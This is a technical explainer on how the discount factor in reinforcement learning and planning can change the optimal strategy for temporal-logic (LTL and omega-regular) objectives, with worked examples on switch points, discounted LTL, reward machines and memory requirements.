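# How the discount factor changes the optimal strategy for temporal-logic objectives

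## Temporal objectives, discounting and why the best strategy can change

A temporal-logic objective is a requirement on the whole future of a system, such as that a robot must eventually reach a certain room or must return to its charger again and again. Engineers write such objectives in a formal language, and planning or reinforcement-learning software searches for a strategy that meets the objective as reliably as possible. The software usually does this indirectly, by maximising a discounted sum of rewards in which a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than one. Late successes therefore count for less than early ones, so the strategy with the highest discounted sum need not be the one most likely to meet the objective. Whether the two agree can depend on γ.

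### Two routes to one goal

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal, an objective written in temporal logic as F goal ("eventually goal"). It can take a slow route, which always reaches the goal in 10 steps, or a fast route, which reaches it in 1 step with probability 0.9. If the fast route fails, the robot falls into a pit and never gets out.

The F goal sets no deadline, so the slow route is better, with a success probability of 1 against 0.9. Now suppose that arriving at step k is worth γ^k and failing is worth 0. The slow route arrives at step 10, so its value is γ^10. The fast route arrives at step 1 with probability 0.9, so its value is 0.9γ. The slow route is better when γ^10 > 0.9γ, which simplifies to γ^9 > 0.9, or γ > 0.9^(1/9) ≈ 0.988. Below that threshold, the fast route is better.

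At a discount factor of 0.95, the fast route is worth 0.855 and the slow route 0.599, even though the slow route needs only 10 steps and substantial weight remains on roughly 1/(1−γ) = 20 steps (the effective horizon). At 0.99, the slow route is worth more, 0.904 to 0.891. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in general terms, with the objective of reaching a target giving 1 to every run that ever visits it and discounted learning giving γ^k to a run that first visits it at step k.

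The calculation works for any two such routes. Suppose the slow one arrives after m steps with probability p_slow and the fast one after n steps, n < m, with probability p_fast. Their values are p_slow·γ^m and p_fast·γ^n, and these are equal at the switch point

γ* = (p_fast / p_slow)^(1/(m − n)).

The switch point γ* depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and the number of extra steps. If the fast route is at least as reliable as the slow one, the ratio is one or more, so there is no switch point below one and the fast route is optimal at every discount factor. Otherwise, the two routes are equally good at γ*, as is any random choice between them. The slow route is optimal at every discount factor above γ*, which makes it Blackwell-optimal, meaning optimal at every discount factor close enough to one.

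Two changes to the numbers show how far the switch point can move.

| Slow route | Fast route | Switch point | Values at γ = 0.99 (slow, fast) | Values at γ = 0.999 (slow, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, certain | 1 step, 10% risk | 0.9^(1/9) ≈ 0.988 | 0.904, 0.891 | 0.990, 0.899 |
| 100 steps, certain | 1 step, 10% risk | 0.9^(1/99) ≈ 0.9989 | 0.366, 0.891 | 0.905, 0.899 |
| 100 steps, certain | 1 step, 1% risk | 0.99^(1/99) ≈ 0.9999 | 0.366, 0.980 | 0.905, 0.989 |

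So 0.99 gives the more reliable route in the first case and the less reliable one in the other two, and 0.999 still fails in the third. The third row may look odd at first, because a smaller risk calls for a discount factor closer to one. But the risk is all that counts against the fast route, and when it shrinks, a milder penalty on delay is enough to outweigh it. For small risks the rule of thumb is 1 − γ* ≈ r/(m − n), where r is the relative loss of success probability, 1 − p_fast/p_slow. Dividing the risk by ten and multiplying the extra steps by ten therefore have about the same effect on the distance from one. (The cost of getting it wrong does shrink with the risk: one run in a hundred instead of one in ten.)

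Real routes rarely have a fixed length. If the slow route arrives after a random number of steps T, its value is p_slow times the average of γ^T over the runs that arrive. Because γ^T is convex in T, this value is at least p_slow·γ^m, where m is the average length of those runs. Using m in the formula can therefore underestimate the slow route's value but never overestimate it, so any error in the comparison favors the fast route, provided the fast route's length is fixed.

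The discounted value changes little near the switch point, even though the best strategy changes. Between γ = 0.988 and γ = 0.989, the best achievable value in the original example rises only from 0.889 to 0.895, while the success probability of the best strategy jumps from 0.9 to 1. No discount factor below one is close enough to one for every problem. Even at γ = 0.9999, a fast route with a 10% risk of failure beats a safe route that is 1,054 steps longer. This is a simple case of a more general impossibility result. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) treats it as well known that no translation of temporal-logic objectives into discounted rewards can preserve optimality in every model without using the transition probabilities.

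### The terms, on the same example

The two-route problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a fixed probability distribution over the next state. Its twelve states are the start, nine places along the slow route, the goal and the pit. A labelling function assigns to each state the basic facts that hold there, called atomic propositions. The only proposition here is "goal", which holds only in the goal state.

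A strategy, which many papers call a "policy", is a rule for picking the next action based on what has happened so far. A memoryless strategy picks it based only on the current state. The robot has one real decision, at the start, so there are two deterministic strategies to compare. In larger models, the number of memoryless deterministic strategies is still finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of states.

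Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses objectives as formulas that combine atomic propositions with "not", "and" and two temporal operators. X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before it. Two other common operators are defined from these. F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always") abbreviates not-F-not-φ. Nesting F and G gives objectives that no finite stretch of behaviour can show to be satisfied or violated. G F a means that at every step, a holds then or later, so a holds infinitely often. F G a means that a holds forever from some step on. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) illustrates such objectives with a robot among coloured zones. F G yellow requires the robot to reach the yellow zone and stay there, and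 adding G not-blue forbids it from ever entering the blue zone.

An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite run, so a run that reaches the goal after a million steps satisfies F goal just as much as one that reaches it at once. A strategy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run under it makes the formula true. In the example, these probabilities are 1 and 0.9. The discounted return is instead the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ..., where r_t is the reward at step t. The formula does not determine these rewards, so someone has to choose them.

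LTL formulas belong to a larger class, the omega-regular objectives, which are all the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. A standard example of one that LTL cannot express is "a holds at every second step, whatever happens in between". The automaton is usually a Büchi automaton, which reads the run's labels one at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For F goal, two states suffice, "not yet" and "done", where "done" is accepting and has no way out. With a reward of 1 for every step in "done", a run that arrives at step k has a return of γ^k/(1−γ). The extra factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for both routes, so the switch point does not change.

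### A small automaton and its product

The automaton for G F a ("visit a again and again") also has two states, but here a run can leave the accepting state.

| Automaton state | Next state if a holds | Next state if a does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | q1 | q0 |
| q1 (accepting) | q1 | q0 |

A run visits q1 infinitely often exactly when a holds infinitely often. As an example, a robot moves in an MDP with two states, "floor" and "charger", and a holds at the charger. On the floor the robot can wait, which keeps it there, or go, which takes it to the charger with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it on the floor. At the charger its only action is to leave, which returns it to the floor in one step.

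The product MDP runs the MDP and the automaton side by side. Each of its states pairs an MDP state with an automaton state, and the automaton moves according to the label of the MDP state the robot is leaving. Starting from (floor, q0), the robot can reach three pairs.

| Product state | Action | Next product state |
|---|---|---|
| (floor, q0) | go | (charger, q0) with probability 0.8, (floor, q0) with 0.2 |
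| (floor, q0) | wait | (floor, q0) |
| (charger, q0) | leave | (floor, q1) |
| (floor, q1), accepting | go | (charger, q0) with probability 0.8, (floor, q0) with 0.2 |
| (floor, q1), accepting | wait | (floor, q0) |

The product registers each visit to the charger one step late, which multiplies every strategy's return by the same γ and so doesn't change how the strategies rank. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this convention, while in Voloshin and colleagues' version the automaton reads the label of the state just entered.

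A robot that always chooses "go" satisfies G F a with probability 1, and one that always waits satisfies it with probability 0. A lazy robot that goes only one time in a thousand, at random, also satisfies it with probability 1, because it still returns to the charger infinitely often. Rewarding each accepting visit sharply distinguishes the lazy robot from the one that always goes, even though both have the same satisfaction probability.

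In this small case the automaton adds little, because the MDP state already shows whether the robot is charging. Le and colleagues give an example where the automaton is necessary, in which a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Whether the car should drive to the station depends on whether it has already been there, and its position on the road does not show this. Their automaton distinguishes no visit, one visit and more than one, so a memoryless strategy on the product can do what would need memory on the original MDP. Some formulas, such as F G a, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The usual remedy is an automaton with a few optional jumps, each representing a guess that the final phase of the run has begun. In the product, each jump becomes an extra action for the strategy. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and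 Mean-Payoff Objectives*, note that not every nondeterministic automaton is suitable, since the right guess may depend on future events, but that every omega-regular objective has a suitable one.

An example about reaching a goal matters for all omega-regular objectives because the product contains regions where the robot can, with probability 1, remain for ever and keep visiting accepting states. Maximising the satisfaction probability therefore means maximising the probability of reaching such a region. Palasamudram and colleagues accordingly treat reachability as the core problem for the whole class. The trade-off between delay and risk also arises when the robot must keep visiting a charger for ever, since the charger, like a goal, can lie behind a slow safe corridor or a fast risky one. The frequency of later visits then complicates the trade-off further.

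### A preference or a device

Whether the fast route at γ = 0.95 is a mistake depends on why the discount factor is there.

Discounting may express something the user wants. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argued that discounting should be brought over from economics because a potential bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, start from the objective that every request eventually gets a response. A system that answers at once and a system with very long waits both satisfy it, but an engineer who cares about quality will want the first to score higher. They therefore put discounting into the temporal operators. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version of this logic in which the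 discounted formula F_λ goal has the value λ^n on a run that first reaches the goal at step n. For a user with that objective, γ^10 and 0.9γ are the quantities to compare, and at γ = 0.95 the fast route is the right answer.

Such a user should still check how much the discount factor penalizes delay. With a discount factor γ, a delay of d steps reduces the discounted success probability by a fraction 1 − γ^d. At γ = 0.95, a nine-step delay reduces it by 37%, so a one-step route that fails in 36 runs out of 100 would beat a route that is certain to arrive after ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the same delay reduces it by less than 9%. The penalty also depends on how long a step lasts. If a modeller halves the time step without changing γ, the discount rate per second doubles. Replacing γ with √γ keeps the rate the same.

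Much of the work on reinforcement learning for LTL uses discounting as a computational tool, not as a model of impatience. Bozkurt and colleagues want only the strategy with the highest satisfaction probability. They use discounting so that a standard learning algorithm can find it, and they arrange the rewards so that a strategy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches one. Kazemi and colleagues explain more generally that discounting makes the mathematics tractable by keeping an infinite sum of rewards finite, but that it favours the short term, and that moving γ very close to one to compensate slows learning and can make it unstable.

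Alur and colleagues give a small example of how discounting helps learning. A system is in a safe state and should stay there for ever. It has two actions, one perfectly safe and the other with a tiny probability δ of leaving the safe state for good, and the learner does not know which is which. No number of trials fixed in advance is enough to tell them apart, because δ may be too small for that many trials to detect. Under discounting, a run that leaves at step k is worth 1 − λ^k, so a distant failure hardly counts and either action is nearly optimal when δ is small. With λ = 0.99 and δ = one in a million, repeating the wrong action for ever has a discounted value of about 0.9999, but its satisfaction probability is 0 because the system will eventually leave the safe state. Discounting makes the problem learnable by giving little weight to late failures, so whether it is appropriate depends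 on whether the user cares about a failure after a million steps.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the performance metric, which is what the user wants, from the learning metric, which is what the algorithm optimises. The metric gap is the performance lost by optimising the second instead of the first. With satisfaction probability as the performance metric, the gap in the two-route example is 0.1 everywhere below the switch point and 0 above it. In the paper's own experiments, where the performance metric was the total reward within 12 steps, a higher discount factor did not always narrow the gap. In one task, an agent with a high discount factor took the longer route to the large reward first and had too little time left for the small one, so low factors did better. In another,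 where wind could blow the agent into a penalty unless it took a detour, an intermediate factor did best, but no factor closed the gap. A user with a hard deadline is thus in a third position, because discounting is only a device for that user too, but moving the factor closer to one does not reliably close the gap as it does for F goal.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake for discounting to favour a strategy that is less likely to satisfy the objective. Voloshin and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. Action A always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that is in an accepting state at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Ordinary discounting with a reward for each accepting visit favours B whenever α is between one half and one and the discount factor γ is close enough to one. Voloshin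 and colleagues call this "catastrophic myopic behavior", since A satisfies the objective with certainty. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) repeats the example with α = 0.99, where discounting favours B at every γ above about 0.01. Jackermeier and Abate accept that B is the wrong choice by satisfaction probability, but still discount every time step because in practice they often prefer a strategy that needs fewer steps even if it succeeds slightly less often.

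Both positions are coherent, but the example fits Jackermeier and Abate's reason imperfectly. For F goal, discounting every step measures promptness, but in the choice between A and B it mainly measures how often the accepting state recurs, which is not necessarily what a user who wants quick progress has asked for. Raising γ does not help, because the problem is in the reward.

Anyone choosing a discount factor, or judging a strategy found with one, first has to decide whether delay itself matters. If it does, the discount factor is part of the objective. It can be too high or too low to reflect how much delay matters, and a strategy that gives up some satisfaction probability for speed may be what the user wants. If delay doesn't matter, any loss of satisfaction probability is an error, however high the strategy's discounted return, and a discount factor is wrong when it lies on the wrong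 side of a switch point.

In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) observes that when one algorithm is run with two discount factors, it is not clear which of the two optimal strategies is "better". He recommends that papers report the discount factor used in training separately from the one used in evaluation. If a temporal objective includes a preference for promptness, the two should be equal. If discounting is only a technical device, papers should report the undiscounted satisfaction probability alongside the training discount factor.

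## Writing discount factors into the logic

Discounted LTL attaches a discount factor to each temporal operator, so a formula gives every run a score between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected score. A single operator adds nothing new, since F_λ goal reproduces the two-route calculation, with its switch point at 0.988. With several operators, a contradiction can score almost one half, a system that is certain to fail can score 0.99, and the best strategy may have to count steps without limit.

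### Scores instead of truth values

The central definition, which Alur and colleagues adapt from Almagor and colleagues, is that of "until". If ρ_i is the part of the run ρ from step i onwards, then

V(φ U_λ ψ, ρ) = sup over i ≥ 0 of min{ λ^i · V(ψ, ρ_i), and λ^j · V(φ, ρ_j) for every j < i }.

For each step i, the definition multiplies the value of ψ at that step by λ^i and caps the result at the lowest discounted value of φ at any earlier step. The score is the highest result over all i. If φ is fully true at every step before i, the cap has no effect, because λ^j is larger than λ^i for every earlier step j. The other values follow from this definition and a few simple rules.

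| Formula | Value on a run |
|---|---|
| p | 1 if p holds at step 0, otherwise 0 |
| not-φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ or ψ; φ and ψ | the larger of the two values; the smaller |
| X_λ φ | λ times the value of φ from step 1 onwards |
| F_λ p | λ^n if p first holds at step n; 0 if it never holds |
| G_λ p | 1 − λ^n if p first fails at step n; 1 if it never fails |
| F_λ1 G_λ2 p | the largest λ1^n (1 − λ2^m) over all unbroken stretches of p, where n is the starting step and m the length |
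| G_λ1 F_λ2 p | 1 minus the largest λ1^n (1 − λ2^m) over all unbroken stretches without p |

For a stretch that never ends, λ2^m counts as 0.

Alur and colleagues discount every operator, including X, and use only exponential discounting. Almagor and colleagues leave X undiscounted and keep the ordinary U beside the discounted one, so a user of their logic can decide which delays lower the score. Suppose the objective is that every request gets a response, and a system answers every request at once except one, a million steps in, which it never answers. With an ordinary G on the outside and a discounted F inside, this system scores 0. If the outer operator is G_0.99 instead, the missed request barely lowers the score. Almagor and colleagues score a whole system by its worst run, while Alur and colleagues use the expected value over runs.

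Discounting can give not-X_λ p and X_λ not-p different scores, although not-X p and X not-p are equivalent in ordinary LTL. With λ = 0.9, a run on which p fails at step 1 scores 1 on not-X_λ p and 0.9 on X_λ not-p. Software that simplifies formulas with the usual LTL equivalences can therefore change the scores and, inside a larger formula, the best strategy.

### What each factor in F_λ1 G_λ2 p rewards

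In F_λ1 G_λ2 p, the discounted version of F G p, λ1 sets the reward for starting a stretch of p early and λ2 sets the reward for making it long. These rewards can conflict. Suppose that on run A, p holds for the first 100 steps and never again, while on run B it fails for the first 100 steps and then holds forever. Only B satisfies F G p, but with both factors at 0.99, A scores 1 − λ2^100 ≈ 0.634 and B scores λ1^100 ≈ 0.366.

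Raising either factor alone to 0.999 puts B ahead. Raising λ1 reduces the penalty for B's late start and lifts B's score to 0.905. Raising λ2 makes 100 steps count for less and cuts A's score to 0.095. If the two factors are equal, B overtakes A once they exceed 0.5^(1/100), or about 0.993.

G_λ1 F_λ2 p, the discounted form of "again and again", penalises gaps between visits. λ2 sets how fast the penalty grows with the length of a gap, and λ1 sets how fast it shrinks the later a gap begins. A gap that begins late enough barely lowers the score, even if it lasts for ever. With both factors at 0.99, a robot that visits its charger at every tenth step scores 0.914, while a robot that sits at the charger for 1,000 steps and then leaves for good scores 0.99996, although it violates G F p. The periodic robot scores higher only when the factors exceed about 0.9965.

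### Two subformulas that compete

Alur and colleagues use the formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ not-p to show how odd optimal strategies can become. Without discounting, the formula is a contradiction, since it requires p to hold always and to fail at some point. With discounting, G_λ p is by definition the negation of F_λ not-p, so if one has value v, the other has value 1 − v. The conjunction takes the smaller of the two values, so its value can be anything up to one half.

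Their MDP has two states. The system starts in a state where p holds, and at each step it can stay or move to a state where p fails, from which it cannot return. If p first fails at step k, G_λ p is worth 1 − λ^k and F_λ not-p is worth λ^k, so the run scores

v(k) = min{λ^k, 1 − λ^k}.

Leaving later raises the value of the first part of the objective but lowers the value of the second, and never leaving scores 0. The best time to leave is when the two values are equal, at λ^k = 1/2, or k = log 0.5 / log λ.

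| λ | log 0.5 / log λ | Best whole number of steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.58 | 7 | 0.478 |
| 0.99 | 68.97 | 69 | 0.4998 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 693 | 0.4999 |

The best stay is thus about 69% of the effective horizon, whatever λ is. To stay that long, the strategy has to count steps, so its memory grows in proportion to 1/(1−λ). A memoryless strategy that instead leaves with a fixed probability at each step does worse, scoring at most about 0.26 when λ is close to one.

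The best score approaches 1/2 as λ tends to 1, but at λ = 1 every strategy scores 0. This happens because the best strategy changes with λ. For any fixed k, λ^k tends to 1 and 1 − λ^k tends to 0, so the score of leaving after k steps tends to 0. But the larger k is, the closer λ must be to 1 before that score gets near 0, and at every λ below 1 some k still scores near its peak. Taking the limit for each strategy and then choosing the best gives 0, whereas choosing the best strategy at each λ and then taking the limit gives 1/2.

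Leaving after k steps and leaving after k + 1 steps are equally good when λ^k + λ^(k+1) = 1, which happens at λ = 0.618 for k = 1, 0.755 for k = 2 and 0.819 for k = 3. Every k has one such switch point, and these points approach one as k grows. No strategy therefore stays optimal as λ approaches one, so no Blackwell-optimal strategy exists. In the two-route problem, by contrast, a single strategy was optimal at every discount factor above 0.988.

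This kind of trade-off can also arise without an outright contradiction. F_λ goal ∧ G_λ safe is a sensible objective, but in some models the system cannot stay safe forever. Suppose one plan reaches the goal at step 10 and becomes unsafe at step 11, while another reaches it at step 60 and becomes unsafe at step 70. At λ = 0.99 they score 0.105 and 0.505. Both violate the undiscounted objective. The second scores higher because it postpones the failure, even though it takes six times as long to reach the goal. A user may well want this ranking. But a strategy with no chance of satisfying the original formula can score near one half, so the score alone is not evidence of partial success.

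### A safety objective that tolerates certain failure

Because G_λ penalizes late failures less, it can reverse the order in which G ranks two strategies, even when it is the only objective. For example, a plant that should stay safe forever might have two available strategies. Under the "leaky" strategy, the plant fails with probability 0.0001 at every step. Under the "one-off" strategy, it fails at the first step with probability 0.02 and never fails after that. The probability of satisfying G safe is 0 for the leaky strategy and 0.98 for the one-off strategy.

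If the failure probability per step is q, the first failure comes at step n with probability q(1−q)^(n−1). Averaging 1 − λ^n over n gives the leaky strategy the score

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λq).

| λ | Leaky strategy | One-off strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 0.995 | 0.9805 | 0.9801 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.980 |
| 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.980 |

The ranking of the strategies reverses at about λ = 0.9951. In general, if the one-off strategy is safe forever with probability s, the switch happens near the λ that satisfies (1−λ)/λ = q·s/(1−s). A slower leak moves this point closer to 1 (about 0.9995 at q = 0.00001), so the more slowly the plant fails, the easier it is to choose a discount factor that hides the failure.

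The value of G_λ safe is also the probability that the plant closes down before it fails, if it closes at random with probability 1 − λ at each step. At λ = 0.99 the plant runs for about 100 steps on average, and over such a short life the leaky strategy is safer. A user can therefore choose λ to match how long the system will be in service. For a plant that should run for a million steps, the matching λ is 0.999999, at which the leaky strategy scores 0.01.

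### Other ways to discount a formula

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, make the random closing time part of the logic. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, and the value of a formula is the probability that the run satisfies it within these random windows. If an operator survives each step with probability λ, F and G have exactly the values in the table above. (A reader who copies a parameter from the paper should check its meaning, since the symbol μ stands for survival in one place and for expiry in another.)

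The two logics differ once a formula has more than one operator. Geometric LTL gives each operator its own window, so it multiplies probabilities where discounted LTL takes the smaller value. In the example of competing subformulas, leaving after k steps would score λ^k(1 − λ^k) in geometric LTL. This peaks at 1/4, compared with 1/2 in discounted LTL, but the best time to leave is the same. Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear.

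Littman and colleagues also give a reason for discounting a formula instead of state rewards. In their example, a robot should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One action leads through a bad state for a single step and then to the goal. The other leads cleanly to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the robot slips into a bad state and stays there. Only the second action can succeed. With a reward of 1 at the goal, a penalty r for each step in a bad state and γ = 0.8, the second action scores higher for any r above 0.16 when p = 0.1, but for no penalty when p = 0.3. One bad step subtracts r, while a permanent stay subtracts r/(1−γ) with probability p, so a penalty can only help if p < 1 − γ. Raising γ shrinks this range. The formula (not-bad) U_λ goal gives the first action 0 and the second (1−p)λ², which ranks them correctly at every λ, because a single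 bad state already violates the formula and further ones don't lower its value.

Almagor and colleagues instead allow any discount function η that is strictly decreasing and tends to 0, such as η(i) = 1/(i+1). In an extension, the discounted values can tend to a number other than 0, such as 1/2 for a user who is ambivalent about the distant future. Their algorithm decides whether every run of a non-probabilistic system scores at least a given threshold. For exponential discounting, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary LTL model checking.

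The shape of the discount function affects strategies as well as scores. With 1/(i+1), the certain ten-step route from the two-route problem is worth 1/11 and the risky one-step route is worth 0.9/2, so the fast route is better. If a corridor of d steps leads to the junction, the values become 1/(d+11) and 0.9/(d+2), and the slow route is better once d exceeds 79. A planner at the start of a 100-step corridor would therefore choose the slow route, but would switch to the fast one if it planned afresh at the junction. Exponential discounting avoids this reversal because a common delay multiplies both values by the same factor. With other discount functions, even a plain "eventually" may require a strategy that keeps track of the time.

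### Unequal factors can require unlimited memory

Exponential discounting loses this advantage when a formula has two different factors. Alur and colleagues prove that, for some MDP and some formula, every finite-memory strategy scores strictly less than the best possible value. In their MDP, a robot waits in a hall until a door opens, which happens with a fixed probability at each step. It then enters room 1, where p1 holds, and can stay as long as it likes before moving to room 2, where p2 holds and from which it cannot leave. The formula is

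F_λ1 G_λ2 p1 ∧ F_λ2 p2, with λ1 < λ2 < 1.

If the robot waits k0 steps in the hall and then spends k1 steps in room 1, the run scores

min{ λ1^k0 (1 − λ2^k1), λ2^(k0+k1) }.

The first term rises with k1 and the second falls, so the best k1 is within one step of the point where they are equal. Solving for that point gives

k1 ≈ log(1 + (λ2/λ1)^k0) / log(1/λ2).

Because λ2/λ1 is greater than one, the optimal length of stay in room 1 grows without bound as the wait in the hall gets longer. The numbers below use λ1 = 0.9 and λ2 = 0.99.

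| Steps in the hall | Best stay in room 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 74 |
| 10 | about 127 |
| 50 | about 475 |
| 100 | about 948 |

A long wait reduces the first term more than the second, so the robot can let the second term shrink further while it improves the first. To do this exactly, it must remember how long it waited. A strategy with finitely many memory states must treat some waiting times alike when it enters room 1, even though their best stays differ. Every waiting time has positive probability, so a wrong choice for even one lowers the expected score.

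If the two factors were equal, the ratio would be one and the best stay would be log 2 / log(1/λ) regardless of the wait, so a counter with a fixed upper limit would be enough.

The loss from finite memory can be very small. After 100 steps of waiting, no choice can score more than 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Alur and colleagues show that for every ε > 0 some finite-memory strategy comes within ε of the best value. They cut the run off after T steps, where T is at least log ε / log λ_max and λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula, because later steps can change the score by at most ε. (The same cut-off makes discounted LTL learnable from samples.) For ε = 0.01, T is 44 at λ_max = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. The strategy stores the whole history of labels up to T. With two propositions there can be 4^T such histories, so the construction proves that a strategy exists but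 is hardly practical for computing one.

### A reward machine when all factors are equal

For formulas in which every operator has the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues restore exact finite memory with a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run's labels and gives a reward at each transition. They build the machine by following the structure of the formula, so that the discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every run.

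- For a proposition p, the machine looks at the first label. If p holds, it pays 1 − λ at every step for ever, which adds up to 1. Otherwise it pays nothing.
- For not-φ, it pays (1 − λ) − c wherever the machine for φ pays c.
- For X_λ φ, it pays nothing at the first step and then starts the machine for φ, which multiplies the total by λ.
- For "φ or ψ", it runs both machines side by side and pays so that its own total always equals the larger of theirs.
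- For F_λ φ, it treats the formula as "φ, or X_λ φ, or X_λ X_λ φ, ..." and starts a new copy of the machine for φ at each step. It drops the copies that can no longer win. The construction for U_λ adds a similar layer for the minimum.

The machine for "or" is hard to keep finite because it must track which of its two parts has the larger total and by how much. It stores the difference between the totals after n steps, divided by λ^n. Each part's reward is at most 1 − λ per step, so from step n onwards it can add at most λ^n to its total. Once the stored number reaches 1 or −1, the part with the smaller total can never end with the larger one, and the machine follows only the other part. Before that happens, the stored number takes only finitely many values, because each part gives a constant reward, either 0 or 1 − λ, for as long as it keeps looping among the same states.

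In the machine for G_λ p ∧ F_λ not-p, the G_λ p part collects 1 − λ per step while p holds, and the F_λ not-p part collects nothing. After n steps the stored difference is (1 − λ^n)/λ^n, which reaches 1 when λ^n falls to 1/2. The machine therefore counts for 7 steps at λ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, which are exactly the best times to leave the states where p holds. It then follows F_λ not-p, which has the smaller value from then on.

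The product of the reward machine and the MDP is an ordinary discounted-reward problem. Standard methods solve it, and the machine's states supply all the memory the strategy needs. But the machine changes with λ. A fixed finite MDP with fixed rewards always has a Blackwell-optimal strategy, whereas here every increase in λ can produce a larger product, so there can be infinitely many switch points.

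The construction fails when the factors are unequal, because dividing by λ^n no longer puts both parts on the same scale. In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed as open whether any algorithm can solve policy synthesis for general discounted LTL in a known MDP. This still appears to be open at the end of 2026, although there are results on related problems. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) adds operators such as averages to the logic of Almagor and colleagues, and looks for near-optimal schedules instead of exactly optimal ones. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) treats an MDP in which the user's utility depends on a discounted sum of rewards and may jump at finitely many thresholds. It shows how to compute a finite-memory strategy within ε of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of intervals between thresholds,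 1/ε and the numerical values of some other parameters. With equal factors the score is a discounted sum, so this method might help a user who wants the strategy most likely to score above, say, 0.9. It does not cover a formula whose parts decay at different rates.

### Letting several factors tend to one

Raising all the discount factors towards one can recover the undiscounted objective, depending on where the factors appear in the formula and how fast each one rises.

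De Alfaro and colleagues put discount factors into the mu-calculus, a language that defines properties using equations that relate a state's value to its successors' values. For "eventually goal", the value is 1 at the goal and elsewhere equals the best expected value one step later. Without discounting, this equation can have many solutions. If a robot can wait where it is, giving every state the value 1 also solves the equation, even though a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal. The least solution is the true probability of reaching the goal. For "always safe", the correct value is the greatest solution.

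With a discount factor α below one, each equation has exactly one solution. *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003) restates the theorem that identifies the limit of this solution as α tends to one. The limit is the least solution of the undiscounted equation if the discount takes the form α·next, where "next" is the value one step later, and the greatest if it takes the form (1 − α) + α·next. F_λ and G_λ use these two forms, since 1 − λ^n equals (1 − λ) + λ(1 − λ^(n−1)).

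Objectives such as G F and F G need both forms. Let T be a set of states. Outside T, the value of a state is α·next, and inside T it is (1 − β) + β·next. De Alfaro shows that the order in which α and β tend to one determines which objective these equations describe. If α tends to one first, they give the probability of visiting T infinitely often, G F T. If β tends to one first, they give the probability of staying in T from some point on, F G T.

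The closing-time picture explains why. At each step, a run stops with probability 1 − β if it is in T and 1 − α if it is outside, and it earns 1 if it stops in T. If α is much closer to one than β, a run that keeps returning to T almost certainly stops there and earns 1. If β is much closer to one than α, a run that keeps leaving T almost certainly stops outside it, even if it leaves rarely. A run that starts in T and then alternates between T and the outside satisfies G F T but not F G T, and its value is (1 − β)/(1 − αβ).

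| α (outside T) | β (inside T) | Value of the alternating run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.990 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.010 |

When the factors are equal, the value tends to the fraction of time spent in T, which is an average reward rather than either of the two temporal objectives.

Taking the limits one after another is awkward in practice because software needs specific numbers for all the factors at once. Gimbert and Zielonka (2007), in *Limits of Multi-Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the values in an MDP also converge when several factors move together at different speeds. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, extend this result from MDPs to games in which two players take turns, and from values to strategies. They give each state a priority, a positive whole number π, and set its discount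 factor to 1 − w(1−t)^π, where w is a positive weight and t tends to one. With weights of 1 and t = 0.99, states of priority 1 get the factor 0.99 and states of priority 2 get 0.9999, as in the first and last rows of the table. In the limit, the only states that count are those with the lowest priority number that recurs infinitely often.

Gimbert and Zielonka prove that for t close enough to one, the optimal memoryless strategies stop changing and are also optimal for the limiting objective. By choosing priorities and rewards, a user can make that objective any parity condition, and every omega-regular objective can be translated into a parity condition with a suitable automaton. However, a strategy can be optimal for the parity condition without being optimal at discount factors near one. Gimbert and Zielonka leave open how close to one t has to be.

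The two discount factors must tend to one at different speeds, so that the ratio of the stopping probability inside T to that outside T grows without limit. Suppose the objective is G F T and this ratio is instead fixed at ten. As both factors tend to one, the value of the alternating run tends to 10/11, but the value of a run that visits T once every 1,000 steps tends to 10/1,009, or about 0.01, even though both runs satisfy G F T.

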